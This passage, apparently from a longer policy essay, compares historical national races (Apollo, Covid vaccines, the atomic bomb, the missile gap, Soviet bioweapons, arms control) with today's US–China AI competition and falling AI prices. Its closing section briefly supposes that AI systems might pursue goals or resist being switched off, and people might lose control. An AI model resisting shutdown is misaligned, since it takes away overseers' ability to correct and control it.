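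The 30-cent estimate is uncertain because an earlier version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) put the figure at $1.60, which would make NASA's spending about as good for the local economy as other government spending. Neither version found that new technology spread to nearby manufacturers, so that result is more certain. The research covers only manufacturing and leaves out NASA's own centres, its grants to universities and any benefits abroad.

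Data on American factories leave out benefits of the space race that matter for judging the common good, such as better storm warnings for farmers in India. From 1963, American weather satellites broadcast pictures that anyone with a fairly cheap receiver could pick up, and dozens of countries did. Apollo was also one of the first large customers for integrated circuits, though the Air Force was buying them for missiles too.

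Wartime research seems to have done more for later invention than Apollo did for productivity. This is partly because the two studies measure different things, but Apollo may also have produced less new knowledge. Kantor says that Apollo combined existing ideas, whereas Gross and Sampat judge that many of the technologies OSRD developed were barely even ideas before the war. If that explains the difference, a race does not guarantee wider benefits, because the quickest way to win may be to use existing knowledge.

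### Deaths and a treaty

The hurry also led to deaths. On 27 January 1967, three American astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, died when fire swept through their Apollo capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the capsule with pure oxygen, left a lot of flammable material inside, and fitted a hatch that the crew couldn't open quickly. Three months later, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, although the uncrewed test flights had gone badly. Soviet leaders wanted a success in the fiftieth year of the revolution. Komarov died when the capsule's parachute failed.

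Schedule pressure wasn't the only cause of either accident, but people in both programmes pressed on despite known problems. Both countries then paused crewed flights, NASA for 20 months while it redesigned the capsule and the Soviet Union for 18 months. They could pause because losing the race would be embarrassing but not dangerous.

American, Soviet and British representatives signed the Outer Space Treaty on the day of the Apollo fire. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, forbids any country to claim the Moon as its territory, and obliges countries to help astronauts in distress. So two rivals can agree on rules while still racing. But the treaty didn't require either of them to slow down, and it mostly banned things that neither badly wanted. Each could already hit the other with missiles launched from the ground. The treaty is a better precedent for a promise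 not to use AI in certain ways than for an agreement on how fast to develop it.

The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union proposed the effort to the World Health Organization in 1958, and its factories supplied much of the vaccine. Americans led the campaign and helped pay for it, and by 1980 the disease was gone. The intensified campaign cost about $300 million, a tiny fraction of Apollo's budget, and probably did far more good. Yet it was often short of money, which suggests that rivalry is better at increasing public spending than at directing it to the most useful projects.

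### The contest for a Covid-19 vaccine

Covid-19 vaccines are a more recent and more mixed case. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Britain authorised the vaccine from the American company Pfizer and the German company BioNTech on 2 December, less than eleven months later, whereas new vaccines had usually taken many years to develop.

National pride played some part in the race for a Covid-19 vaccine, but mostly in unhelpful ways. Companies had other reasons to hurry, since the disease was killing thousands of people a day and they could expect enormous sales. Governments also removed much of the financial risk. The United States committed more than $10 billion, much of it to order doses in advance, so that companies could build production lines before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The result hardly looks like one nation's victory over another, since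 an American company and a German one developed the first widely tested vaccine from a Chinese genome sequence.

The effect of rivalry is clearer in Russia, which approved its own Covid-19 vaccine on 11 August 2020, after trials on 76 people and before any large trial, and named it Sputnik V. A later trial reported about 92 per cent efficacy, though outside scientists questioned the data. But being first was of little use if Russians didn't trust the vaccine, and early in 2021 about six in ten told pollsters that they didn't want it.

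In September 2020, nine Western companies publicly promised not to seek approval for their COVID-19 vaccines until large trials had shown that they were safe and effective. The companies kept the promise even though they were competing with each other. It helped that regulators would have refused an untested vaccine, and that a bad one would have ruined the company that sold it.

Distribution was the worst part. Rich countries bought most of the early supply, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year, and that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had reached the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of its population. Vaccines reached people in Lagos late, but the race still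 left them much better off than they would have been with no vaccine.

### Cheaper AI

AI has already become much cheaper to use, a large public benefit that might be due to a race. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's work on the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman (2026) calculates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given score has fallen by an average of about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

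Benchmarks are only a rough guide to what useful work costs. Some of the fall may also be temporary. In a comment on the Epoch article, Nils Lehr points out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so customers may be paying less than the service costs.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of technical progress and competition. They found a smaller overall fall in price, by a factor of five to ten a year. Their method relies on open-weight models, which any company with suitable chips can run and sell access to, so no seller can charge much more than the chips cost. A fall in the price of these models should therefore reflect better technology rather than lower profit margins. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. That leaves a factor of roughly 1.7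 to 3.3 for hardware and competition together.

This calculation shows how developers cut their costs, but not their reasons for doing so. Competition may matter more than the calculation suggests, because companies look for better algorithms partly to undercut each other.

It also doesn't show whether the pressure came from Chinese or American competitors. The strongest evidence for Chinese pressure comes from summer 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and later that month OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then about three weeks old, by 80 per cent. Liu (2026) adds in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that Anthropic dropped a plan to charge more for its Sonnet 5 model. Sonnet cost $10 per million tokens of output (tokens are short pieces of text that models process), compared with $4.40 for a model from China's Zhipu. Eight of the ten most used models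 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, were Chinese.

OpenAI attributed the price cuts to efficiency gains that its own models had helped produce, according to Moyo (2026) in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, mentions Chinese start-ups as well as Google, Microsoft and customers who had begun to watch their bills. These explanations can both be true, since efficiency makes a price cut possible and competition gives a company a reason to pass the savings on.

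Data on what American businesses pay suggest that competition at home matters more. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. The average price per million tokens fell by 41 per cent between March and September, from $1.15 to 68 cents. OpenAI was taking business from Anthropic by charging about half as much, and many customers were switching to cheaper models from the same companies. Only 3.6 per cent of businesses on Ramp used open-source or Chinese models.

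Ramp probably misses companies such as Airbnb, which use Chinese models without paying for them. A competitor can also hold prices down without winning many customers, if sellers know buyers could switch. Even so, Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that people exaggerate the threat from open models, because the leading companies keep making their own models cheaper. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna in September at 50 cents per million output tokens. Its predecessor had cost $6 at its launch in July.

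Competition from Chinese companies also differs from rivalry between the United States and China. If the two governments were on excellent terms, Zhipu and Moonshot would still want customers and would probably reach them more easily. National rivalry often divides the market. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so a video creator in Chengdu whom Liu interviewed has to use Claude through a private network and keeps losing his account. Export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to serve customers anywhere.

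Rivalry may have helped the public if a wish for national prestige kept Chinese AI models open. Officials reportedly came to support DeepSeek's open release only after it won admiration around the world. But the same rivalry also gives Beijing a reason to close Chinese models.

The price cuts also depend on the contest being close. A company that is two years ahead of everyone can charge what it likes for its best model. So this benefit favors having several good competitors, and it would shrink if one country gained the long lead that many advocates of racing want. Models of racing also predict the least safety when the contest is close, so close competition may be making AI both cheaper and riskier for the public.

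### Who receives the gains

Low prices help poor users most relative to their income. Suppose a student in Lagos asks an AI model 20 questions a day, and each question and each answer is 500 tokens long. This would have cost her about $26 a year at the July launch price of GPT-5.6 Luna. At GPT-6 Luna's price, it costs about $2.20 a year, much less than the phone and data plan she needs to use it.

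Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks on the best models had stayed level or risen, because newer models are larger and "think" for longer. The price of a given level of performance does fall over time, so buyers with less money can get it later. If that price falls 13-fold a year, a buyer with a tenth of the money waits about 11 months to afford what a richer one has now, and a buyer with a hundredth waits about 22 months. The wait is probably longer in practice, since Epoch finds that the decline slows to less than fivefold a year once a level of performance is two years old.

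AI is useful enough for homework or medical advice that a delay of a year or two matters little, but the delay could matter a great deal for defence against hackers, who may have the newer model.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet. But the profits and the best-paid jobs go to a few rich countries, because they have most of the large models and nearly all the venture investment. Open-weight models narrow that gap a little. A Nigerian company can adapt one to Yoruba or Hausa and keep the income, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. The company still needs chips to run the model, and it depends on Chinese or American developers to release the next one.

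### Conditions for a useful race

The successful cases are too few to prove a rule, and people remember them partly because they went well. Still, they share some features that help explain the results.

In the best cases, the prize was fairly harmless. Landing on the Moon gave America no power over the Soviet Union, which carried on much as before. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity (how bad it is for one side if the other wins) was low, so neither side had much reason to risk a disaster in order to win. A race for AI customers is similar, but a race for a decisive strategic advantage would give the winner power over the loser. The same companies, and often the same models, are now involved in both races.

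Racers also did better when they couldn't hide their failures. The Apollo fire led to a public investigation and hearings in Congress. Six years earlier, a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet Union kept his death secret until 1986. News of it might not have saved the Apollo crew, since NASA already knew that oxygen feeds fires, but it would have been hard to ignore. This is a good argument for the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in 2026, provided they use it to report embarrassing incidents.

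A failure in the space race or a vaccine trial also harmed relatively few people, and the survivors could learn from it. The Hugging Face break-in was a failure of that kind. A large loss of control over AI might leave no one able to investigate it.

Finally, other people benefited only when the winners shared what they had made. Sharing was easiest when copies cost little to make, as with satellite pictures and radar manuals, and hardest when giving a dose to one person meant another went without. AI falls between the two, because copying a model costs almost nothing but running it takes scarce chips. A government that sees its best models as the key to national power also has a strong reason not to share them.

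## Past national races that did harm or rested on error

Governments have also raced for weapons, and several times they badly misjudged the rival. Readers can compare the cases below by asking what a government believed about its rival, what was true, what harm the hurry did, and whether anyone could have stopped. Historians write more about famous mistakes than about warnings that proved right, so these cases can't show how often governments misjudge their rivals.

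### The German bomb

America set out to build an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. The fear was reasonable, since scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the German government had begun a uranium research programme the next spring. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led part of the American work, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs on America in 1943, a year before America expected to have its own. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had seen no intelligence about the German project. He assumed, correctly, that German physicists knew what he knew. But at about that time Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

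The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while definite possibilities of a German bomb remained. In February the war secretary, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that America was probably in a race with Germany. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed Allied troops across Europe, studied captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) quotes a passage in which he later called this evidence "irrefutable". But according to Wellerstein, even Goudsmit wanted further confirmation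 at the time.

Groves's caution made sense, since a mistake could have left Hitler with the only atomic bomb. But it also meant that almost nothing short of Germany's defeat could remove the reason to hurry. The work continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then the target was Japan, which nobody thought was close to having a bomb. The Federation of American Scientists says people on the project came to assume that America would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any. Fewer than a dozen people had a say in the policy, and they never took seriously a group of Chicago scientists who tried to reopen the question.

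Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, once it was clear that Germany was out of the race. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that Groves had already shocked him in March 1944 by saying over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this some forty years later, and Groves may have put it differently. Most colleagues who shared Rotblat's doubts stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Security officers, who had wrongly suspected Rotblat of spying, let him go only if he kept his reasons to himself, so his departure on Christmas Eve 1944 could hardly persuade anyone to follow him.

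The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between about 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Historians still disagree about whether they shortened the war enough to save more lives than they took. The rush to build them also caused other problems. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the builders had to freeze their factory designs before research on three unproven processes was finished. The Conversation's *The Cold War's toxic legacy* reported that cleaning up the waste at Hanford, which made plutonium, had already cost about $50 billion and would take over $100 billion more. Later official estimates are higher. Much of that waste, though, dates from the Cold War rather than the wartime rush.

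The American government could have stopped the project, since it controlled the money, the factories and the staff, but the project had gained new purposes by the time its original one disappeared. A defender of the decision to continue could add that the Soviet Union had started its own project in 1943 and would have built a bomb eventually. It did so in August 1949, almost four years earlier than American experts expected, according to the historian Houghton. Spies at Los Alamos had helped, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American one. The American project, begun as a race against Germany, which had given up, therefore saved the Soviet Union time.

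### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to America. That November, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. America planned to have 65 by 1961. This supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

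The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier error, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. Air Force analysts had believed that the Soviet Union would soon have about 500 long-range bombers, roughly what it would need to attack all the targets they thought it had chosen. CIA economists studied the tail numbers of Soviet bombers and found that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten as the forecast assumed. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast but kept the assumption about Soviet aims, so they forecast 500 missiles instead.

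Forecasts for 1961 then fell as the evidence improved:

| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBMs expected or believed ready in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | All agencies, assuming a crash programme | 500 by the end of the year |
| February 1960 | Air Force | about 200 by mid-year |
| February 1960 | CIA | about 140 by mid-year |
| February 1960 | Army and Navy | about 50 by mid-year |
| September 1961 | All agencies except the Air Force | 10–25 launchers |
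| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 launchers |

Historians now usually say that only about four were operational. America had been ahead since 1961 at the latest, and probably since 1959.

*National Intelligence Estimate*, the September 1961 estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, also found 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of western Europe. American politicians had exaggerated the missile threat to America, but the threat to people in Hamburg or Paris was as serious as the intelligence agencies had thought.

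Many people gained from the error. The Air Force had a reason to believe in a large Soviet force, since it would justify a large American one, while the Army and Navy had a reason to doubt it. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions, got his alarming figures from a former aide who worked for Convair, the maker of America's Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained, because his boasts about mass-producing missiles made his country look stronger than it was. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in lobbying over AI.

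The analysts had no photographs of most places where Soviet missiles might be, so a lack of evidence could mean either that there were no missiles or that the Soviets had hidden them well. Their estimates were therefore not simply lies. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepts that the agencies' estimates contributed to the scare but says they didn't cause it, and puts more weight on the shock of Soviet successes in 1957. The CIA was defending its own record, though the shock was certainly real.

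President Eisenhower had better information than his critics, because American U-2 spy planes were photographing the Soviet Union, but he couldn't reveal the flights to answer them. In August 1960 the first successful spy satellite brought back more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights. Within about a year, satellites had covered enough of the country to settle the question.

By then the scare had shaped policy. The government had started or sped up about a dozen weapons programmes after 1957, and even after learning the truth, Kennedy's administration built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, acknowledged in 1967 that with better information America wouldn't have needed so large an arsenal. Many historians also think that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because he had so few that could reach America from Soviet soil. If so, fear of a Soviet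 lead that didn't exist helped to produce an American lead, which then helped to cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. The Soviet build-up came later. A subsequent American estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, projected 205 to 235 Soviet launchers by mid-1964.

### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the country had destroyed its stocks by the middle of 1971. In 1972, America, Britain, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union was then secretly beginning a huge expansion of its own programme. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the programme's civilian part, describes stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons each of plague and smallpox. Soviet scientists also genetically engineered bacteria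 to resist antibiotics, although the weapons the military stockpiled were of older kinds.

Some people in the Soviet programme believed that America was cheating too. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the most detailed history of the programme after interviewing about a dozen of its former scientists. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they conclude that Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production at least partly because of this false belief. In the late 1960s American agencies used double agents to feed Moscow false information, and after Nixon's decision they suggested that a secret American programme continued. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this deception a "horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened Soviet suspicions.

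However, the evidence that the deception mattered is thin. A presentation of the book's findings, CISSM (2013), says that the available papers of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, never mention it and that no informant had heard of it. Soviet security officers told scientists that America was doing the same work, but never showed them proof. Leaders may simply have seen a chance to get ahead after America stopped. Soviet biologists were also far behind in genetics and, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, "played the military card" to get money for it. The most important Soviet documents are still secret, so nobody can say how much each motive contributed.

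The Soviet biological weapons programme killed at least 66 Soviet citizens in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The government blamed tainted meat. The programme's military value is much less clear. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not find out whom the Soviet Union planned to attack with the weapons or in what circumstances.

People who distrust agreements with rivals have good reason to cite this case. America gave up its weapons before the treaty existed, and the Soviet Union responded by building more. The Soviets then broke the treaty for 18 years. Even Soviet leaders had trouble finding out what their own officials were doing, and after Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, the military obstructed his attempts to check. Russia now denies ever having an offensive programme, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that Western officials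 still doubt its compliance.

But the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect. Britain's draft included verification and a ban on research, and American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The treaty hadn't led the Soviet Union to destroy its stockpiles, but by November 1986 the Politburo was planning to destroy them, along with the equipment for filling weapons, because it expected a future treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors to its factories. The military delayed this into 1990, and advanced research continued. The first lesson CISSM lists is that a state can cheat successfully when there is no verification. In 2001 America rejected a draft agreement that would have added verification.

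### Two scares that faded

In June 1963, a day after Pan Am took options on the Anglo-French Concorde, President Kennedy announced that America would help to build its own supersonic airliner. Supporters warned for years that America would otherwise lose exports, jobs and its lead in aviation. Both rival planes did get built, and the Soviet Tu-144 first flew in December 1968, two months before Concorde. But critics objected to the American project's cost, noise and possible damage to the ozone layer, and in March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop funding it, after the government had spent about $1 billion.

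The predicted defeat never came. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers on just 55 flights. One Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing 14 people. American companies kept most of the world market with larger, slower aircraft such as the Boeing 747. In 1973 America also banned civil supersonic flight over its territory, which closed many of the routes Concorde might have flown and made coming first less valuable. Seattle did lose jobs when America stopped, and Concorde gave European companies practice in working together, which helped them later at Airbus.

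The other scare was about AI and began in 1982, when Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. In a widely read book, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could dominate the industry. American companies formed a research consortium under a retired admiral, Bobby Ray Inman, and Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research in 1984. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a Strategic Computing programme and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade, while Japan spent roughly $400 million on its project.

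The Japanese project produced specialised machines that few people wanted, and ordinary computers soon overtook them. The American programme also missed its most ambitious goals, although its money helped to develop chips and parallel computing. Unlike in the missile gap scare, people were right about the rival's intentions. Japan was trying to lead in AI, but they greatly overestimated what its plan would achieve. Nobody died as a result, and Americans got some useful research, as they did after Sputnik.

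Both scares faded because the technology fell short of expectations. That is little reassurance about today's AI, which already works well and is improving quickly. The supersonic vote is more useful as evidence that a democracy can turn down a race for national prestige, at least when taxpayers are paying for it.

### Arms races and war

Individual cases can't show whether arms races usually lead to war, so political scientists have counted how often they do. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. In 1983 Paul Diehl repeated the study with different rules and got a very different result.

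| Study | Disputes during an arms race | Of these, ended in war | Other disputes | Of these, ended in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Much of the disagreement between Wallace and Diehl comes from how they counted wars. Wallace treated each pair of opponents as a separate case, so the two world wars, with many countries on each side, accounted for many of his 26 wars. Diehl combined cases that belonged to the same war, which left 13.

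They also defined an arms race differently. Wallace multiplied the growth rates of the two countries' military spending. But growth of 50 per cent on one side and 2 per cent on the other gives the same product as 10 per cent on both, so his measure could count one country's build-up as a race. Diehl required both countries to increase spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. In his data, wars were still more common after arms races, but only 12 disputes followed one, and a difference this large in that direction would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

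In 1997, Susan Sample tried to settle the argument by testing competing measures on the same disputes. She found that disputes were more likely to become wars when both sides had been building up their forces. She later found that this link largely disappeared after 1945, perhaps because nuclear weapons made great powers more careful. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) studied long-standing rivals, whether or not they were in a dispute, and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl (2011) found the danger mainly in rivalries that had already lasted a long time.

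None of this proves that arms races cause wars. Countries that expect to fight buy weapons, so the expectation of war could explain both the arms races and the wars. A study that starts with disputes also misses any arms race that prevented a dispute. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that arming can be a state's best choice in some conditions, for example when new technology is making its existing weapons obsolete. Supporters of an AI race would say this is happening now.

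The studies give some reason to worry about a long, hostile rivalry in which both sides are arming. But they measure military spending, which is a poor guide to a contest between companies over software. Even if the link is causal, Wallace's 82 per cent does not belong in an estimate of the danger from AI.

### Treaties between rivals

America and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and they made a series of agreements to limit their weapons. In 1963 they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1972 the two superpowers capped their long-range missile launchers and strictly limited defences against missiles. The INF Treaty of 1987 required them to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed 2,692. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about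 12,000.

Some people argue that strength made these agreements possible, and the INF Treaty is their best example. The Soviet Union had aimed new SS-20 missiles at western Europe, and in 1979 NATO decided to deploy its own missiles while offering to negotiate. When the American missiles began to arrive in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years later, Moscow agreed to abolish the whole class of missiles. It would probably have been much less willing to do so if NATO had had nothing to trade.

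However, the same strength had brought no agreement before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. He wanted to cut military spending, thought about security very differently from his predecessors, and accepted inspections inside Soviet missile bases, which earlier leaders had refused. Those who credit Western strength can reply that Western pressure helped bring him to power or change his mind, but this is much harder to prove than the claim that NATO had something to trade because of its missiles.

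America did not always use a lead in weapons to get an agreement. Around 1970 it was several years ahead with missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The 1972 arms agreement with the Soviet Union left these missiles out, partly because America wanted to keep its advantage. The Soviet Union deployed its own from the mid-1970s, on larger missiles, and American officials then worried that these could destroy America's missiles in their silos. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated for America, later said he wished he had thought through the consequences. A plan for America to win a lead in AI first and trade it for safety afterwards could fail in the same way, because a country may find its lead too valuable to trade until the lead has gone.

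Arms control also came late. It took 18 years from the first nuclear explosion to the test ban, 27 to the first limits on missiles, and 42 to the INF Treaty. In the meantime the world came close to nuclear war over Cuba, and the race harmed people far from either country. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Its fallout made Marshall Islanders ill and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The 1963 ban protected people from most such fallout, but it didn't slow the arms race, because both countries moved their tests underground.

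Not all of the arms control agreements have lasted. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### How AI differs

Governments paid for the atomic bomb, the missiles and most of the American supersonic airliner, so a government could end each project by withdrawing its money. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so Congress can't stop it with a budget vote. Congress would have to pass a law that binds companies whose owners expect large profits.

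AI also has hundreds of millions of ordinary users. A missile in a silo provides no civilian benefit, so two countries that scrap missiles equally give up very little. They would give up more by agreeing to limit AI, because a limit could delay medicines or cheap tutoring. But commercial use also makes some mistakes about a rival less wasteful. If America builds too many data centres because it overestimates China, its companies can still use them, whereas it had no peaceful use for most of its extra missiles.

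An AI model is much easier to copy than a nuclear bomb. The Soviet Union needed four years, spies and an enormous industrial effort to match the first American bomb, while someone who steals a model needs only enough chips to run it. AI work may also be harder to detect than nuclear missiles, whose silos inspectors could count from space. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer match because it hid inside civilian work. At Vector, a large virus institute, only 30 of 4,200 staff had clearance to know that the work was for offensive weapons, according to CISSM. A secret AI project might share a building and most of its staff with an ordinary company, though it would still need many chips, which are easier to track than bacteria.

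The largest difference with AI is that people might lose control of the technology itself. Nuclear weapons can go off by accident, but they don't pursue goals or resist attempts to switch them off. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues used known physics to calculate that it wouldn't. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for superintelligence. Overestimating a rival would therefore be more dangerous in an AI race than it was in the 1950s. America's unnecessary missiles mostly sat in their silos, but a company that rushed out an AI system to beat an imaginary competitor would be putting it into use.

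Shared danger can also give rivals a reason to help each other. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War America told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. America gained from this because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. They argue that countries should share ways to align AI for the same reason. That would be a harder choice, though, because permissive action links don't make warheads more powerful, while a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.
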